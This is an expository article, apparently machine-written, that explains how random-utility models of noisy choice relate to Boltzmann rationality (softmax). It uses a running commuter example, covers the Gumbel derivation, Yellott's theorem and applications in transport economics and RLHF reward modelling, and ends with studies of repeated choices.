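# How random-utility models of noisy choice differ from Boltzmann rationality, and where each is used

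## What are the two models, and what problem do they solve?

Random-utility models and Boltzmann rationality are mathematical models of noisy choice, in which people pick different things from the same set of options. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers have mostly used random-utility models, while researchers in robotics and machine learning have mostly used Boltzmann rationality, also called the softmax rule. Both groups want to infer people's preferences from their choices.

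The problem is that people choose inconsistently. A commuter who owns a car and lives near a bus stop drives on most days and takes the bus on others, with no visible change in fares or traffic. Two neighbours with the same income and the same journey make opposite choices. The simplest theory of choice, in which people always take the option they like best, does not explain either case. If the commuter drives on Monday, she must like the car at least as much as the bus, and if she takes the bus on Tuesday, she must like the bus at least as much as the car, so she must be exactly indifferent. An analyst who reasons this way reaches the same conclusion whether the commuter takes the bus once a year or every second day, and so ignores the most useful information in the data, which is how often she chooses each.

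### The definitions

A *menu* is the set of options open to the chooser on one occasion, here the car and the bus. A *choice probability* is the probability that the chooser takes a particular option from a menu. Analysts estimate it from how often the chooser, or people like her, take that option. An option's *utility* is a number that is higher the more the chooser likes the option. Both models convert utilities into choice probabilities.

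In a random-utility model the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, but the utilities themselves vary from one occasion or one person to the next. Each option x has a fixed part u(x), its *systematic utility*, which the analyst tries to estimate, and a random part ε(x), its *shock*. The chooser takes the x on the menu that maximises

u(x) + ε(x)

and the choice probability of x is therefore the probability that its total is at least as high as every other total:

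P(x from menu M) = Pr[ u(x) + ε(x) ≥ u(y) + ε(y) for every y in M ].

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) calls this the additive random utility model. In the most general version, the whole utility function is drawn at random, without being split into two parts. Every version requires that the distribution of utilities not depend on the menu. For example, opening a train line gives the commuter a new option but doesn't change how much she likes the bus.

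Suppose the car has systematic utility 1 and the bus 0, and each gets an independent shock of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The car's total utility is then 2 or 0, and the bus's is 1 or −1. The bus has the higher total in only one of the four equally likely combinations, when the car's total is 0 and the bus's is 1. So the commuter drives with probability 3/4, even though she always chooses the option she likes best that day.

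Real applications use smoother shocks, and each distribution of shocks defines a different model in the family. Normally distributed shocks give the *probit* model. Independent shocks from the *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, give the *logit* model.

Boltzmann rationality has no shocks. The utilities stay fixed and the choice itself is random, with better options more likely. The probability of choosing option c is

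P(c) ∝ exp( β · E[U(c)] )

where "∝" means "proportional to": to get the probability, one computes the exponential for every option on the menu and divides each by the total. E[U(c)] is expected utility, the average over the outcomes an option might lead to, weighted by their probabilities; a bus that may run late has one such average. The *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply choice follows utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the rule as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and trace its name to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics.

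With the same utilities as before, 1 for the car and 0 for the bus, the commuter drives half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Her share of days driving approaches 100% as β grows. At β ≈ 1.1 she drives three days in four, as in the toy random-utility model, so no amount of data from this one menu could distinguish the two models.

Only the product of β and utility enters the formula, so doubling every utility and halving β does not change the choice probabilities. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change them either. In an additive random-utility model, multiplying the systematic utilities and the shocks by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every utility, also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In both models, choices can therefore reveal only differences in utility relative to the size of the noise.

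### Working backwards from a choice

The analyst observes choices and has to infer the utilities behind them. With either model, the analyst computes how probable the observed choices would have been under each candidate utility function, then favours the candidates that make them more probable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this method for a robot that learns what a person wants. The robot starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any choices. After each choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the Boltzmann probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales so that the total is 1. This is Bayes' rule with the choice model as the likelihood.

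Suppose an analyst has two hypotheses about a new commuter's preferences. If she cares mainly about money, the bus has utility 2 and the car 0. If she cares mainly about time, the car has utility 1 and the bus 0. The analyst considers the hypotheses equally likely, sets β = 1, and sees her take the bus.

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of taking the bus | Prior × probability | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
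| Cares about money | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Cares about time | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The softmax formula gives the values in the middle column, e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. One bus ride raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to 77%. If she drives the next day, that probability falls to about 35%, below its starting point, because the money-minded commuter has the larger utility gap and would rarely drive. Neither candidate drops to zero. Under the noiseless theory, the bus ride would have eliminated the second candidate and the drive the first, so no candidate would remain.

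How much an observer learns from a single choice depends on β. At β = 0.1, the bus ride raises the belief from 50% to only 54%, because the person's choices are nearly random. At β = 5, it raises the belief to 99%. Jeon and colleagues point out that in the limit of perfect rationality, each choice becomes a hard constraint, so the chosen option must have at least as much utility as every other available option.

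The same table works for a random-utility model if we change only the noise. With independent normal shocks of standard deviation 1, the two probabilities in the middle column become 0.92 and 0.24, and the updated belief is 79% instead of 77%.

Nobody enumerates candidates like this at scale. In transport studies, the analyst writes systematic utility as a function of known attributes such as travel time and cost, then finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood). Jeon and colleagues report that the full Bayesian update is often intractable, and that work on reward learning either approximates it or also settles for maximum likelihood, recently by fitting the weights of a neural network. The two literatures differ more in vocabulary than in procedure. Koyejo notes in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models* that choice modellers say "utility"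 where reinforcement learning researchers say "reward".

### Where the models came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two objects repeatedly does not always give the same answer. For example, one weight may feel heavier today and the other tomorrow. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he constructed his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The observer reports whichever weight feels heavier at that moment. Replacing felt weight with utility gives a random-utility model with normal shocks.

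Thurstone also used the model to infer the distance between two objects from how often people judged one greater than the other. In his simplest case, every object's impression varies independently and by the same amount. If an observer then finds the first of two weights heavier 84% of the time, the weights lie about 1.41 standard deviations apart. He thought the method would work equally well for handwriting samples and children's drawings, which have no physical scale. He was more cautious about pooling many judges who each compare a pair once, because the normal curve then becomes an assumption about how people differ from one another, but he considered this safe as long as prejudice did not divide the group.

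In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, placed a condition directly on choice probabilities instead of deriving them from fluctuating impressions. He proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not change when other options are added or removed, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the commuter drives three times as often as she takes the bus, she should still do so after a train line opens, however many trips she now takes by train.

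The condition leads to the exponential in the Boltzmann formula if the odds between two options are also assumed to depend only on the gap d between their utilities, so that they can be written ψ(d). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) retraces the argument. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) for any two gaps. If better options are always more likely to be chosen, the only functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which give the softmax rule. The argument needs at least three options, because the condition doesn't constrain the odds when there are only two.

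Block and Marschak put the random-utility idea in general form in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, published in 1960). They asked whether some probability distribution over preference orderings could have produced a given table of choice probabilities. This question applies to all random-utility models and doesn't require assuming a particular noise distribution.

Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, turned the idea into a practical tool in the 1970s. By his own account in ACCESS Magazine, he began with the thought that self-interest leads people with different tastes to choose different options, so prices and travel times predictably change the share of people choosing each one. He drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and used the logit form. Logit models for several options already existed, but the Academy credits McFadden with deriving one from an economic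 theory of how a population chooses.

McFadden's test case was the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, a San Francisco railway then under construction. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of all work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before it opened and forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden calls the result partly luck, because the team overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses, and the two errors offset each other. The result is better evidence that data on individual choices can support forecasts for a new option than that the logit model was correct in its details.

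The softmax rule spread through robotics and machine learning later, mainly from the 2000s, with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their actions. Jeon and colleagues show that the rule can model very different kinds of behavior. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths they could have taken. When someone switches a robot off, the options are pressing the button and letting the robot carry on, and pressing it is evidence that the robot's next action had low reward. In 2026, Pitis called the rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

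Developers also use the Boltzmann rule to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard model of human choice in this setting, usually with a single fixed β to represent how noisy all the feedback is. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

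### The contrast in the literature

The Boltzmann rule is a random-utility model, since for a single choice it gives the same probabilities as adding independent Gumbel shocks to the options' utilities. Given their history, though, the two models can look like rivals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among the limitations of Boltzmann rationality that it is not the only plausible model of noisy choice, and they offer random-utility models as an alternative that marketing researchers use widely. That is a fair description of the family as a whole, although the family includes the Boltzmann rule.

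Other machine learning papers do connect the two models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces the Boltzmann distribution by assuming that people perceive each option's hidden utility with some perturbation, and gives "multinomial logit" as another name for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives the Bradley–Terry model of RLHF as a random-utility model with Gumbel noise. Using normal noise instead gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which descends directly from the model for lifted weights.

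The contrast that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw therefore has no content until the random-utility model is specified. Replacing the Boltzmann rule with a random-utility model of a single choice may change nothing. The predictions change only if the distribution of the shocks has a different shape, the shocks are correlated across options, or tastes differ from person to person.

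## When do the two models give the same choice probabilities?

A random-utility model reproduces the Boltzmann rule on every menu if its shocks are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. For β = 1, the probability that such a shock falls below a number t is

F(t) = exp(−e^(−t))

A shock is below 0 about 37% of the time, below 1 about 69% and below 3 about 95%. Its mean is about 0.58 and its standard deviation about 1.28. The distribution has a long right tail, so shocks far above the mean are more common than shocks far below it. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, calls this the double exponential distribution.

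### From shocks to the softmax formula

Suppose the commuter can now take a train with systematic utility 2, as well as the car at 1 and the bus at 0. To find the probability that she takes the train, we can fix the train's shock, compute the probability that the car and the bus both have lower total utility than the train, and then average that probability over the distribution of the train's shock.

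If the train's shock is t, its total utility is 2 + t. The car's total utility is lower than this when the car's shock is below 1 + t, which happens with probability F(1 + t). The bus's is lower with probability F(2 + t). Because the shocks are independent, the train has the highest total utility with probability F(1 + t) × F(2 + t). This is 0.69 × 0.87 ≈ 0.60 when the train's shock is 0, 0.93 when it is 2, and 0.25 when it is −1.

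The average has to weight each product by how likely that value of t is, which is the density f(t) = e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). For any option x on the menu,

P(x) = ∫ f(t) · ∏ F(t + u(x) − u(y)) dt

where the product runs over the rivals y. Lee (2024), in *Ch.3 More Models and Properties*, a set of lecture slides, gives this expression for all independent, identically distributed shocks. With normal shocks and several options, a computer has to evaluate the integral numerically. With Gumbel shocks it simplifies, because each rival's factor is

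F(t + u(x) − u(y)) = exp( −e^(−t) · e^(u(y) − u(x)) )

and multiplying exponentials just adds their exponents. The density contributes one more factor, exp(−e^(−t)), which is the same expression with y = x. So if S is the sum of e^(u(y) − u(x)) over every option on the menu, including x itself,

P(x) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−S · e^(−t)) dt.

Substituting z = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of e^(−Sz) for z from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(u(x)) gives the softmax formula:

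P(x) = e^(u(x)) / Σ e^(u(y)).

For the train, S = 1 + e^(−1) + e^(−2) ≈ 1.50, so she takes it with probability 1/S ≈ 0.67. The exponentials of the three utilities are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives a probability of 0.24 that she drives and 0.09 that she takes the bus.

Yellott also presents a shorter proof by the psychologists Holman and Marley. If ε is a Gumbel shock, then e^(−ε) is distributed like the waiting time until a random event. We can picture each option as a bell that rings at random moments, on average 7.39 times an hour for the train, 2.72 for the car and once for the bus, and the commuter takes whichever option rings first. The train accounts for 7.39 of the 11.11 rings expected each hour, so it rings first 67% of the time. IIA also holds, because a fourth bell would not change how often the train rings before the car.

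### β is the inverse of the noise scale

To get the Boltzmann rule for other values of β, we divide every shock by β. The chooser then maximises u + ε/β, which gives the same choice as maximising βu + ε, so the derivation above gives softmax with βu in place of u. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, note that the variance of the noise is π²/(6β²). Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, or 0.43 at β = 3 and 12.8 at β = 0.1. A person whom the Boltzmann literature describes as more rational therefore has smaller shocks in the random-utility model.

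The shocks have the same distribution on every menu, so every softmax rule with fixed utilities and a fixed β is a random-utility model.

Choices reveal only the product of β and utility. Yellott proved that, whatever the shape of the noise, choices can't reveal its scale. Suppose one commuter has utilities 4, 2 and 0 with β = 1, and another has utilities 2, 1 and 0 with β = 2. Both take the train 87% of the time, drive 12% and take the bus 2%. We can't tell from their choices whether the first cares twice as much about her journey or the second has half the noise.

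Researchers who compare values of β therefore have to assume that the strength of people's tastes stays constant. In surveys that ask people to make many choices in a row, researchers estimate β separately for the early, middle and late questions, according to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. They read a rising β as a sign that respondents are learning what they like, and a falling β as a sign of fatigue. But β would also fall if respondents came to care less about the questions.

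In RLHF, developers set the scale of the learned reward and the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the two matters, so tuning them separately wastes effort, and that any claim about the correct temperature (1/β) is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

### Yellott's theorem

Yellott's theorem covers models in which each option's total is a systematic utility plus a shock, and the shocks are independent and share one distribution. Yellott proved that if there are at least three options, and the choice probabilities are known for every menu of two or more of them, IIA holds for all possible systematic utilities only if the shocks are Gumbel. No other noise distribution in these models therefore leads to the same formula. McFadden had published a version in 1974 that needed an extra assumption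 about the noise.

The phrase "for all possible systematic utilities" matters because IIA can hold at some utilities without giving an analyst any information about the noise. If the train, car and bus had equal utility, any independent, identically distributed shocks would give each of them one third of the trips, or half if only two were available, so IIA would hold.

Independence also matters because, as Yellott concluded, choices cannot identify the noise distribution without it. Suppose the commuter's mood adds the same random amount to all three totals each morning. The totals are no longer independent and, depending on how her mood varies, may be far from Gumbel-distributed. But the same total is still highest, so she chooses exactly as before.

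Yellott gave a kind of explanation for why the noise should be Gumbel in particular. Someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later faces a tray with k identical portions of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should not depend on k. Yellott showed that, among models with independent, identically distributed shocks, only those with Gumbel noise have this property. The largest of k Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single shock shifted up by log k. Every drink gets the same shift, so the choice probabilities don't change.

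With other shocks, duplicating every option equally can change the choice probabilities. With the shocks of +1 or −1 from the earlier example, the commuter drives on 75% of days when she has one car and one bus. With ten identical cars and ten identical buses, at least one car almost certainly gets a shock of +1 and reaches a total of 2, which no bus can match, so she drives 99.9% of the time. Gumbel shocks with β = 1 would keep the figure at 73% for any number of copies. This argument assumes that every option has the same number of copies. IIA tends to fail when only one option is duplicated.

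### Why two options are not enough

When the menu has two options, only the difference between their shocks affects the choice. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution called the logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Any other shocks whose difference is logistic would fit choices between two options equally well.

One such distribution is the reversed Gumbel, which has its long tail on the left, so large negative shocks are more common than large positive ones. Reversing both shocks only changes the sign of their difference, which has a symmetric logistic distribution, so the choice probabilities for two options stay the same. But with three options, the Gumbel and the reversed Gumbel give different probabilities. The table uses the same three utilities as before, with β = 1, and adds normal shocks with the same variance.

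| Shocks | Train against car | Train against bus | All three: train | All three: car | All three: bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Normal | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The first two rows give the same choice probabilities for every pair of options. But when the car is also available, the odds of taking the train over the bus stay at 7.4 under the Gumbel and rise to 13 under the reversed Gumbel, which violates IIA. No softmax rule can match the second and third rows, so not every random-utility model is a softmax rule.

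Yellott also cites a distribution, built by the statistician Laha in 1964, that has logistic differences but is neither a Gumbel nor a reversed Gumbel. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott doubted that anyone would base a theory of choice on it, but its existence is enough to show that pairwise data can't establish Gumbel noise. By contrast, pairwise data could in principle establish normal noise, because if the difference between two independent shocks is normal, the shocks themselves must be normal. Yellott conjectured that three options would always be enough to identify the shape of the noise but later found a counterexample, though it doesn't affect the theorem about the Gumbel.

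This limits RLHF in practice, since raters usually compare two responses at a time. Pitis notes that softmax is a natural choice for such comparisons but that IIA doesn't require it. The assumed noise distribution starts to matter when a developer uses a model fitted to pairs to predict which of ten responses people would pick.

### Logit against probit

The most common alternative to Gumbel noise (logit) is normal noise (probit). A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that their predictions for choices between two options are virtually identical. If each normal shock has a standard deviation of 1.2, the probit probability is within one percentage point of the logit probability (with β = 1) at every utility gap. At a gap of 1, people take the better option 73.1% of the time under logit and 72.2% under probit. At a gap of 3, they take it 95.3% of the time under logit and 96.1% under probit.

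The models disagree more about rare choices. At a utility gap of 6, logit predicts that people take the worse option about once in 400 choices, compared with once in 5,000 for probit. This disagreement also affects the utilities an analyst infers. If people choose one option 95% of the time, logit implies a utility gap of 2.9 and probit implies 2.8. If they choose it 99.9% of the time, the implied gaps are 6.9 and 5.2.

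Yellott's theorem concerns exact choice probabilities, but real data sets only provide estimates, so even with three options it can be hard to tell normal shocks from Gumbel shocks. In the table, adding the bus to the menu changes the odds of the train over the car from 2.44 to 2.52 under normal shocks. An analyst would need roughly 40,000 choices from each of the two menus for that change to reach twice its standard error. An analyst who can't reject IIA has learned that the noise is close enough to Gumbel for the menus in question.

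### Softmax without changing utilities

Several researchers have derived the softmax formula for a person with fixed utilities, using different assumptions about why that person would choose unpredictably.

**Maximum entropy.** Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. They express this as the condition that a person's average utility is a certain amount below that of the best option. Many choice patterns satisfy this condition. For example, the commuter could fall 0.42 short on average by taking the train 58% of the time and driving the rest, or by taking the train 67%, driving 24% and taking the bus 9%.

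Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(x) log P(x), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. They reason that any other pattern would assume information about the person that the observer doesn't have. The first pattern has entropy 0.68 and the second 0.83, the highest possible for the same shortfall. The second pattern is the softmax rule with β = 1. The highest-entropy pattern is always a softmax rule, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

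Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but the derivation doesn't support a claim that strong. A person who accepts anything with a utility of at least 1 would never take the bus, yet the softmax rule gives the bus a 9% probability. The derivation justifies the formula as a cautious guess for an observer who knows only the average shortfall, but it doesn't show how the person actually decides.

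It also doesn't specify what stays the same when the menu changes. Suppose the commuter's shortfall is always 0.42. With only the train and the car available, she takes the train 58% of the time, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.3. Adding the bus raises the train's share to 67%. Every random-utility model satisfies *regularity*, which means that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. So if β changes from one menu to the next, a person can follow a softmax rule on every menu and still not fit any random-utility model.

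**Information costs.** Another group of derivations treats careful choice as costly. In the version that Pitis attributes to Ortega and Braun (2013), a person starts from default probabilities P₀ and pays a cost for moving away from them. The cost is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best trade-off between utility and this cost is

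P(c) ∝ P₀(c) · exp(β · u(c))

where a high β means that deviating is cheap. If the defaults are equal, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Matějka and McKay (2015) reach the same form from *rational inattention*, in which the person doesn't know exactly how good each option is and has to pay for information about it.

The defaults can make a large difference. Suppose the commuter's habit is to take the bus four days in five, although the car has utility 1 and the bus 0. With β = 1 she drives 40% of the time. An analyst who fitted the ordinary softmax formula would conclude that she prefers the bus.

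The exponential form depends on how one measures the effort of choosing. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies a general model in which people maximise expected utility plus a non-linear function of the choice probabilities. Softmax is the case where that function is proportional to the entropy. Pitis tried a family of alternatives, holding the utilities of two options fixed while drawing the others at random 500 times. The odds between the two options stayed constant only with the standard entropy. Deriving softmax from the effort of processing information therefore explains it only to the extent that there are independent reasons to think entropy is the right measure of that effort.

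**Noisy comparisons.** Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model how a person reaches a choice. The person moves around the menu, comparing a current favourite with one other option at a time. In each comparison, evidence accumulates with random error until one option's lead reaches a threshold. They prove that this search leads to softmax probabilities, with β equal to the threshold. For a utility gap of 1, the person makes the better choice 73% of the time with a threshold of 1 and 95% of the time with a threshold of 3, matching the commuter's figures for β = 1 and β = 3. Someone under time pressure who settles for less evidence would have a lower β. Unlike the other derivations, this one can be supported by data on how long people take to choose.

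Pitis's theorem is about how an agent should choose and isn't meant to describe people. It assumes that the agent ranks fixed plans with uncertain outcomes by expected utility, as in standard decision theory, and that its preferences stay consistent as a plan unfolds. It also assumes that the agent's choice probabilities satisfy the conditions of Luce's argument, which alone give the softmax rule if there are at least three actions.

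The new part concerns the value of having a menu. Pitis assumes that improving an action never makes the menu worse. He also assumes that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, and he calls this condition *Value IIA*. Together the axioms imply that a menu's value is

V = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · u(x)).

With β = 1, V is 2.41 for the commuter's three options. Without the train it would be 1.31, a loss of 1.09, and 1 − e^(−1.09) gives 0.67, her probability of taking the train. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the car and 0.09 for the bus.

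V is 2.41, which exceeds the average utility of her choices, 1.58, by 0.83. This difference is the entropy of her choice probabilities, which Pitis interprets as the value of being able to choose. Adding the bus to a menu with the train and the car lowers her average utility from 1.73 to 1.58 but raises V from 2.31 to 2.41. In the Gumbel model, the same formula for V gives, apart from a constant, the average total utility (shock included) of the option she takes. Adding the bus therefore makes her better off on average if the noise is a taste, but worse off if it is a mistake.

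Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and that the axioms don't determine β or explain why having a choice is valuable. The theorem is mainly useful for showing a designer who rejects softmax which axiom to drop. It also extends the formula for V to sequences of actions.

### What choices can't show

If two explanations assign the same probability to every possible choice, observing more choices never changes their relative plausibility. For example, one commuter's utilities may fluctuate with Gumbel shocks, while another has fixed utilities but compares options carelessly. Both can take the train 67% of the time, and an analyst could not tell them apart by looking at their journeys.

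Other kinds of evidence could tell the models apart. The information-cost account predicts that a change in habits will change behaviour even if the options stay the same. The comparison account predicts that deadlines will make choices more random. Another test is to ask the commuter for her least favourite option. If she picks the one with the lowest total utility that day, then with Gumbel shocks she would name the bus 70% of the time, the car 24% and the train 5%, because looking for the lowest total reverses the noise distribution. A Boltzmann chooser with fixed utilities who applies the softmax rule to the negative of each utility would name the bus 67% of the time and the train 9%. Luce proved in 1959 that no model with independent, identically distributed shocks can produce softmax probabilities for both questions, except when every option is equally likely. Yellott points out that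 the two models would still agree if the person reversed only the systematic utilities and left the shocks alone, so this test depends on an assumption about how people answer the second question.

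## Is the noise a taste or a mistake?

Sometimes the commuter takes the bus although the car has the higher systematic utility. She may have wanted to read on the way, which the analyst couldn't see, so the bus was better for her that morning. Or she may have misread the clock and caught a bus that made her late, a choice she would reverse if someone pointed out the error. On the taste reading, the shock is part of her utility, so the bus gives her u + ε. On the mistake reading, the shock affects only her choice, so the bus gives her u. Ke (2018) points out in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* that both readings seem to imply the same choices from a single menu.

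Thurstone's account of imperfect perception lies between the two. When his observers misjudged which weight was heavier, a scale could show that they were wrong, so the fluctuation in their impressions was an error. But no instrument can check an impression of how good someone's handwriting is, so it is hard to say how a fluctuation in that impression differs from a fluctuating taste. An impression can also contain real information. If the commuter vaguely feels that the roads are icy, her shock against the car may partly reflect the state of the roads and partly her nerves.

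Econometricians who estimate demand usually interpret the noise as taste, because for them the shock stands for everything about the traveller and the journey that is missing from the data. Researchers who use Boltzmann rationality usually interpret it as mistakes, as the name of the rationality parameter suggests. Neither formula requires its usual interpretation. Ke notes that many economists have used logit as a model of mistakes, following McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 work on games. A 2023 paper by He and Natenzon applies a single choice model both ways. For car sales, the choice probabilities are market shares among rational consumers with different tastes. For individuals, they reflect imperfect information or mistakes.

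### What a menu is worth

The reading matters when someone asks how well off a menu leaves the chooser. If the shocks are tastes, she always gets the option with the highest total utility, so the menu is worth the average of that highest total. With Gumbel shocks, this is the menu value from Pitis's theorem, (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · u(x)), plus a constant of about 0.58/β that drops out of comparisons. If the shocks are mistakes, the menu is worth the average systematic utility of what she takes:

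Σ P(x) · u(x)

Suppose β = 1 and the only option has utility 0. Leaving out the constant, the menu is worth 0 on both readings. If we add an option with utility −1, the chooser takes it 27% of the time. On the taste reading, the menu's value rises to log(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.31, because she takes the new option only when she prefers it, and it then beats the old one by 1.17 on average. On the mistake reading, the value falls to −0.27, because 27% of the time she takes an option that is worse by 1.

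The table repeats the calculation for other additions to the same menu.

| Utility of the added option | How often she takes it | Change in value if shocks are tastes | Change in value if shocks are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 27% | +0.31 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | +1.31 | +0.73 |

On the mistake reading, a terrible option does little harm because she almost never takes it. The most harmful addition has a utility of about −1.28, because she still chooses it fairly often and is noticeably worse off when she does. The two readings converge as β rises. At β = 3, adding the option worth −1 changes the menu's value by +0.02 on the taste reading and −0.05 on the mistake reading.

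If a fixed fraction of every shock is a real difference in value and the rest is misperception, adding the option worth −1 leaves her better off only if the real fraction exceeds about 46%. In the information-cost model described earlier, with equal default probabilities, her loss is 0.38 instead of 0.27, because the effort of steering away from the worse option adds 0.11.

The mistake reading also has the odd consequence that improving every option can lower a menu's value. Ke illustrates this with a logit chooser at β = 1. A menu with one option worth 2 and another that is far worse is worth very close to 2, since she almost never takes the bad one. Raising the options to 2.1 and 1 lowers the menu's value to about 1.83, because she now takes the worse option a quarter of the time. On the taste reading, the second menu is worth more, at 2.39 against 2.00.

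This problem isn't specific to logit. Ke proves that no model can satisfy three plausible conditions at once:

- Improving an option always improves the menu.
- A menu is worth no more than its best option and no less than its worst.
- An option can be ignored once it is bad enough.

The proof starts with two options of equal value, and the second condition gives the menu containing them that same value. The first condition requires the menu's value to fall when one option gets worse, but the third requires it to return to its original value as that option becomes arbitrarily bad. The taste reading avoids this contradiction by giving up the second condition. Under that reading, two options worth 0 make a menu worth 0.69.

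### Offering and removing options

If the noise is taste, removing an option never helps the chooser, whether a transport planner is closing a line or an employer is dropping a pension fund. Leaving aside what the option costs to provide, the loss in expected utility is −log(1 − P)/β, where P is the option's share of choices. At β = 1, closing a line that carries 5% of trips lowers the average traveller's expected utility by 0.05, and closing one that carries 27% lowers it by 0.31. The planner can therefore calculate the loss from usage data without estimating any utilities.

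On the mistake reading, with softmax choices, removing an option helps whenever its utility is below the average the person would get from the remaining options, and this can be true even of a fairly good option. The commuter's train, car and bus have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and she averages 1.58. Without the car, she would take the train 88% of the time and average 1.76. On the taste reading, losing the car would lower her expected utility by 0.28.

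If her noise is error, she does best with the train as her only option, which gives her 2 every day, and an assistant that books her journeys should always book it. The assistant should instead ask her each morning if her noise is taste, because choosing for herself is then worth 2.41. Pitis similarly values choice in artificial agents because an agent that chooses for itself can still adapt, while one that receives the same outcomes from an outside lottery cannot.

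A planner who removes an option because people choose it by mistake needs more evidence than one who leaves the menu alone. The planner has to know which option is best for the person affected, and average utilities estimated from a crowd may hide people whose tastes differ from the majority's. If the noise comes from error, clearer timetables or fee labels may also help without removing anything. Raising β from 1 to 3 reduces the expected loss in utility from having the option worth −1 on the menu from 0.27 to 0.05.

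### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question shows how much of the noise is new each time, because lasting tastes carry over from one choice to the next. Suppose 73% of people choose gamble A over gamble B. If lasting tastes explain the whole split, everyone will give the same answer next week. If everyone has the same systematic utilities and draws a new shock each time, 39% will switch. The new noise isn't necessarily error, though, since a passing mood can also change someone's answer.

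Psychologists and economists have run such tests for decades. In 1969, Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same question. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two separate occasions. Later studies also found frequent reversals. According to the publisher's description of Tomasz Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), the share of reversals is substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials.

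Repetitions that are far apart can't distinguish a changed mood from an error. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) therefore also repeated questions back to back. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten choices between gambles. Some were easy because one gamble was clearly better. In a typical hard one, the first gamble paid 38 tokens with a three-in-four chance and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chance. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. In one part, students saw each question three times, far apart and without warning. In another, they saw seven of the questions three times in a row and knew they would. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round from the two parts, so students had no reason to build a portfolio of different bets.

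When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of students switched answers on at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on hard questions. Even when the repetitions came in a row, between 33% and 48% of students switched on each hard question.

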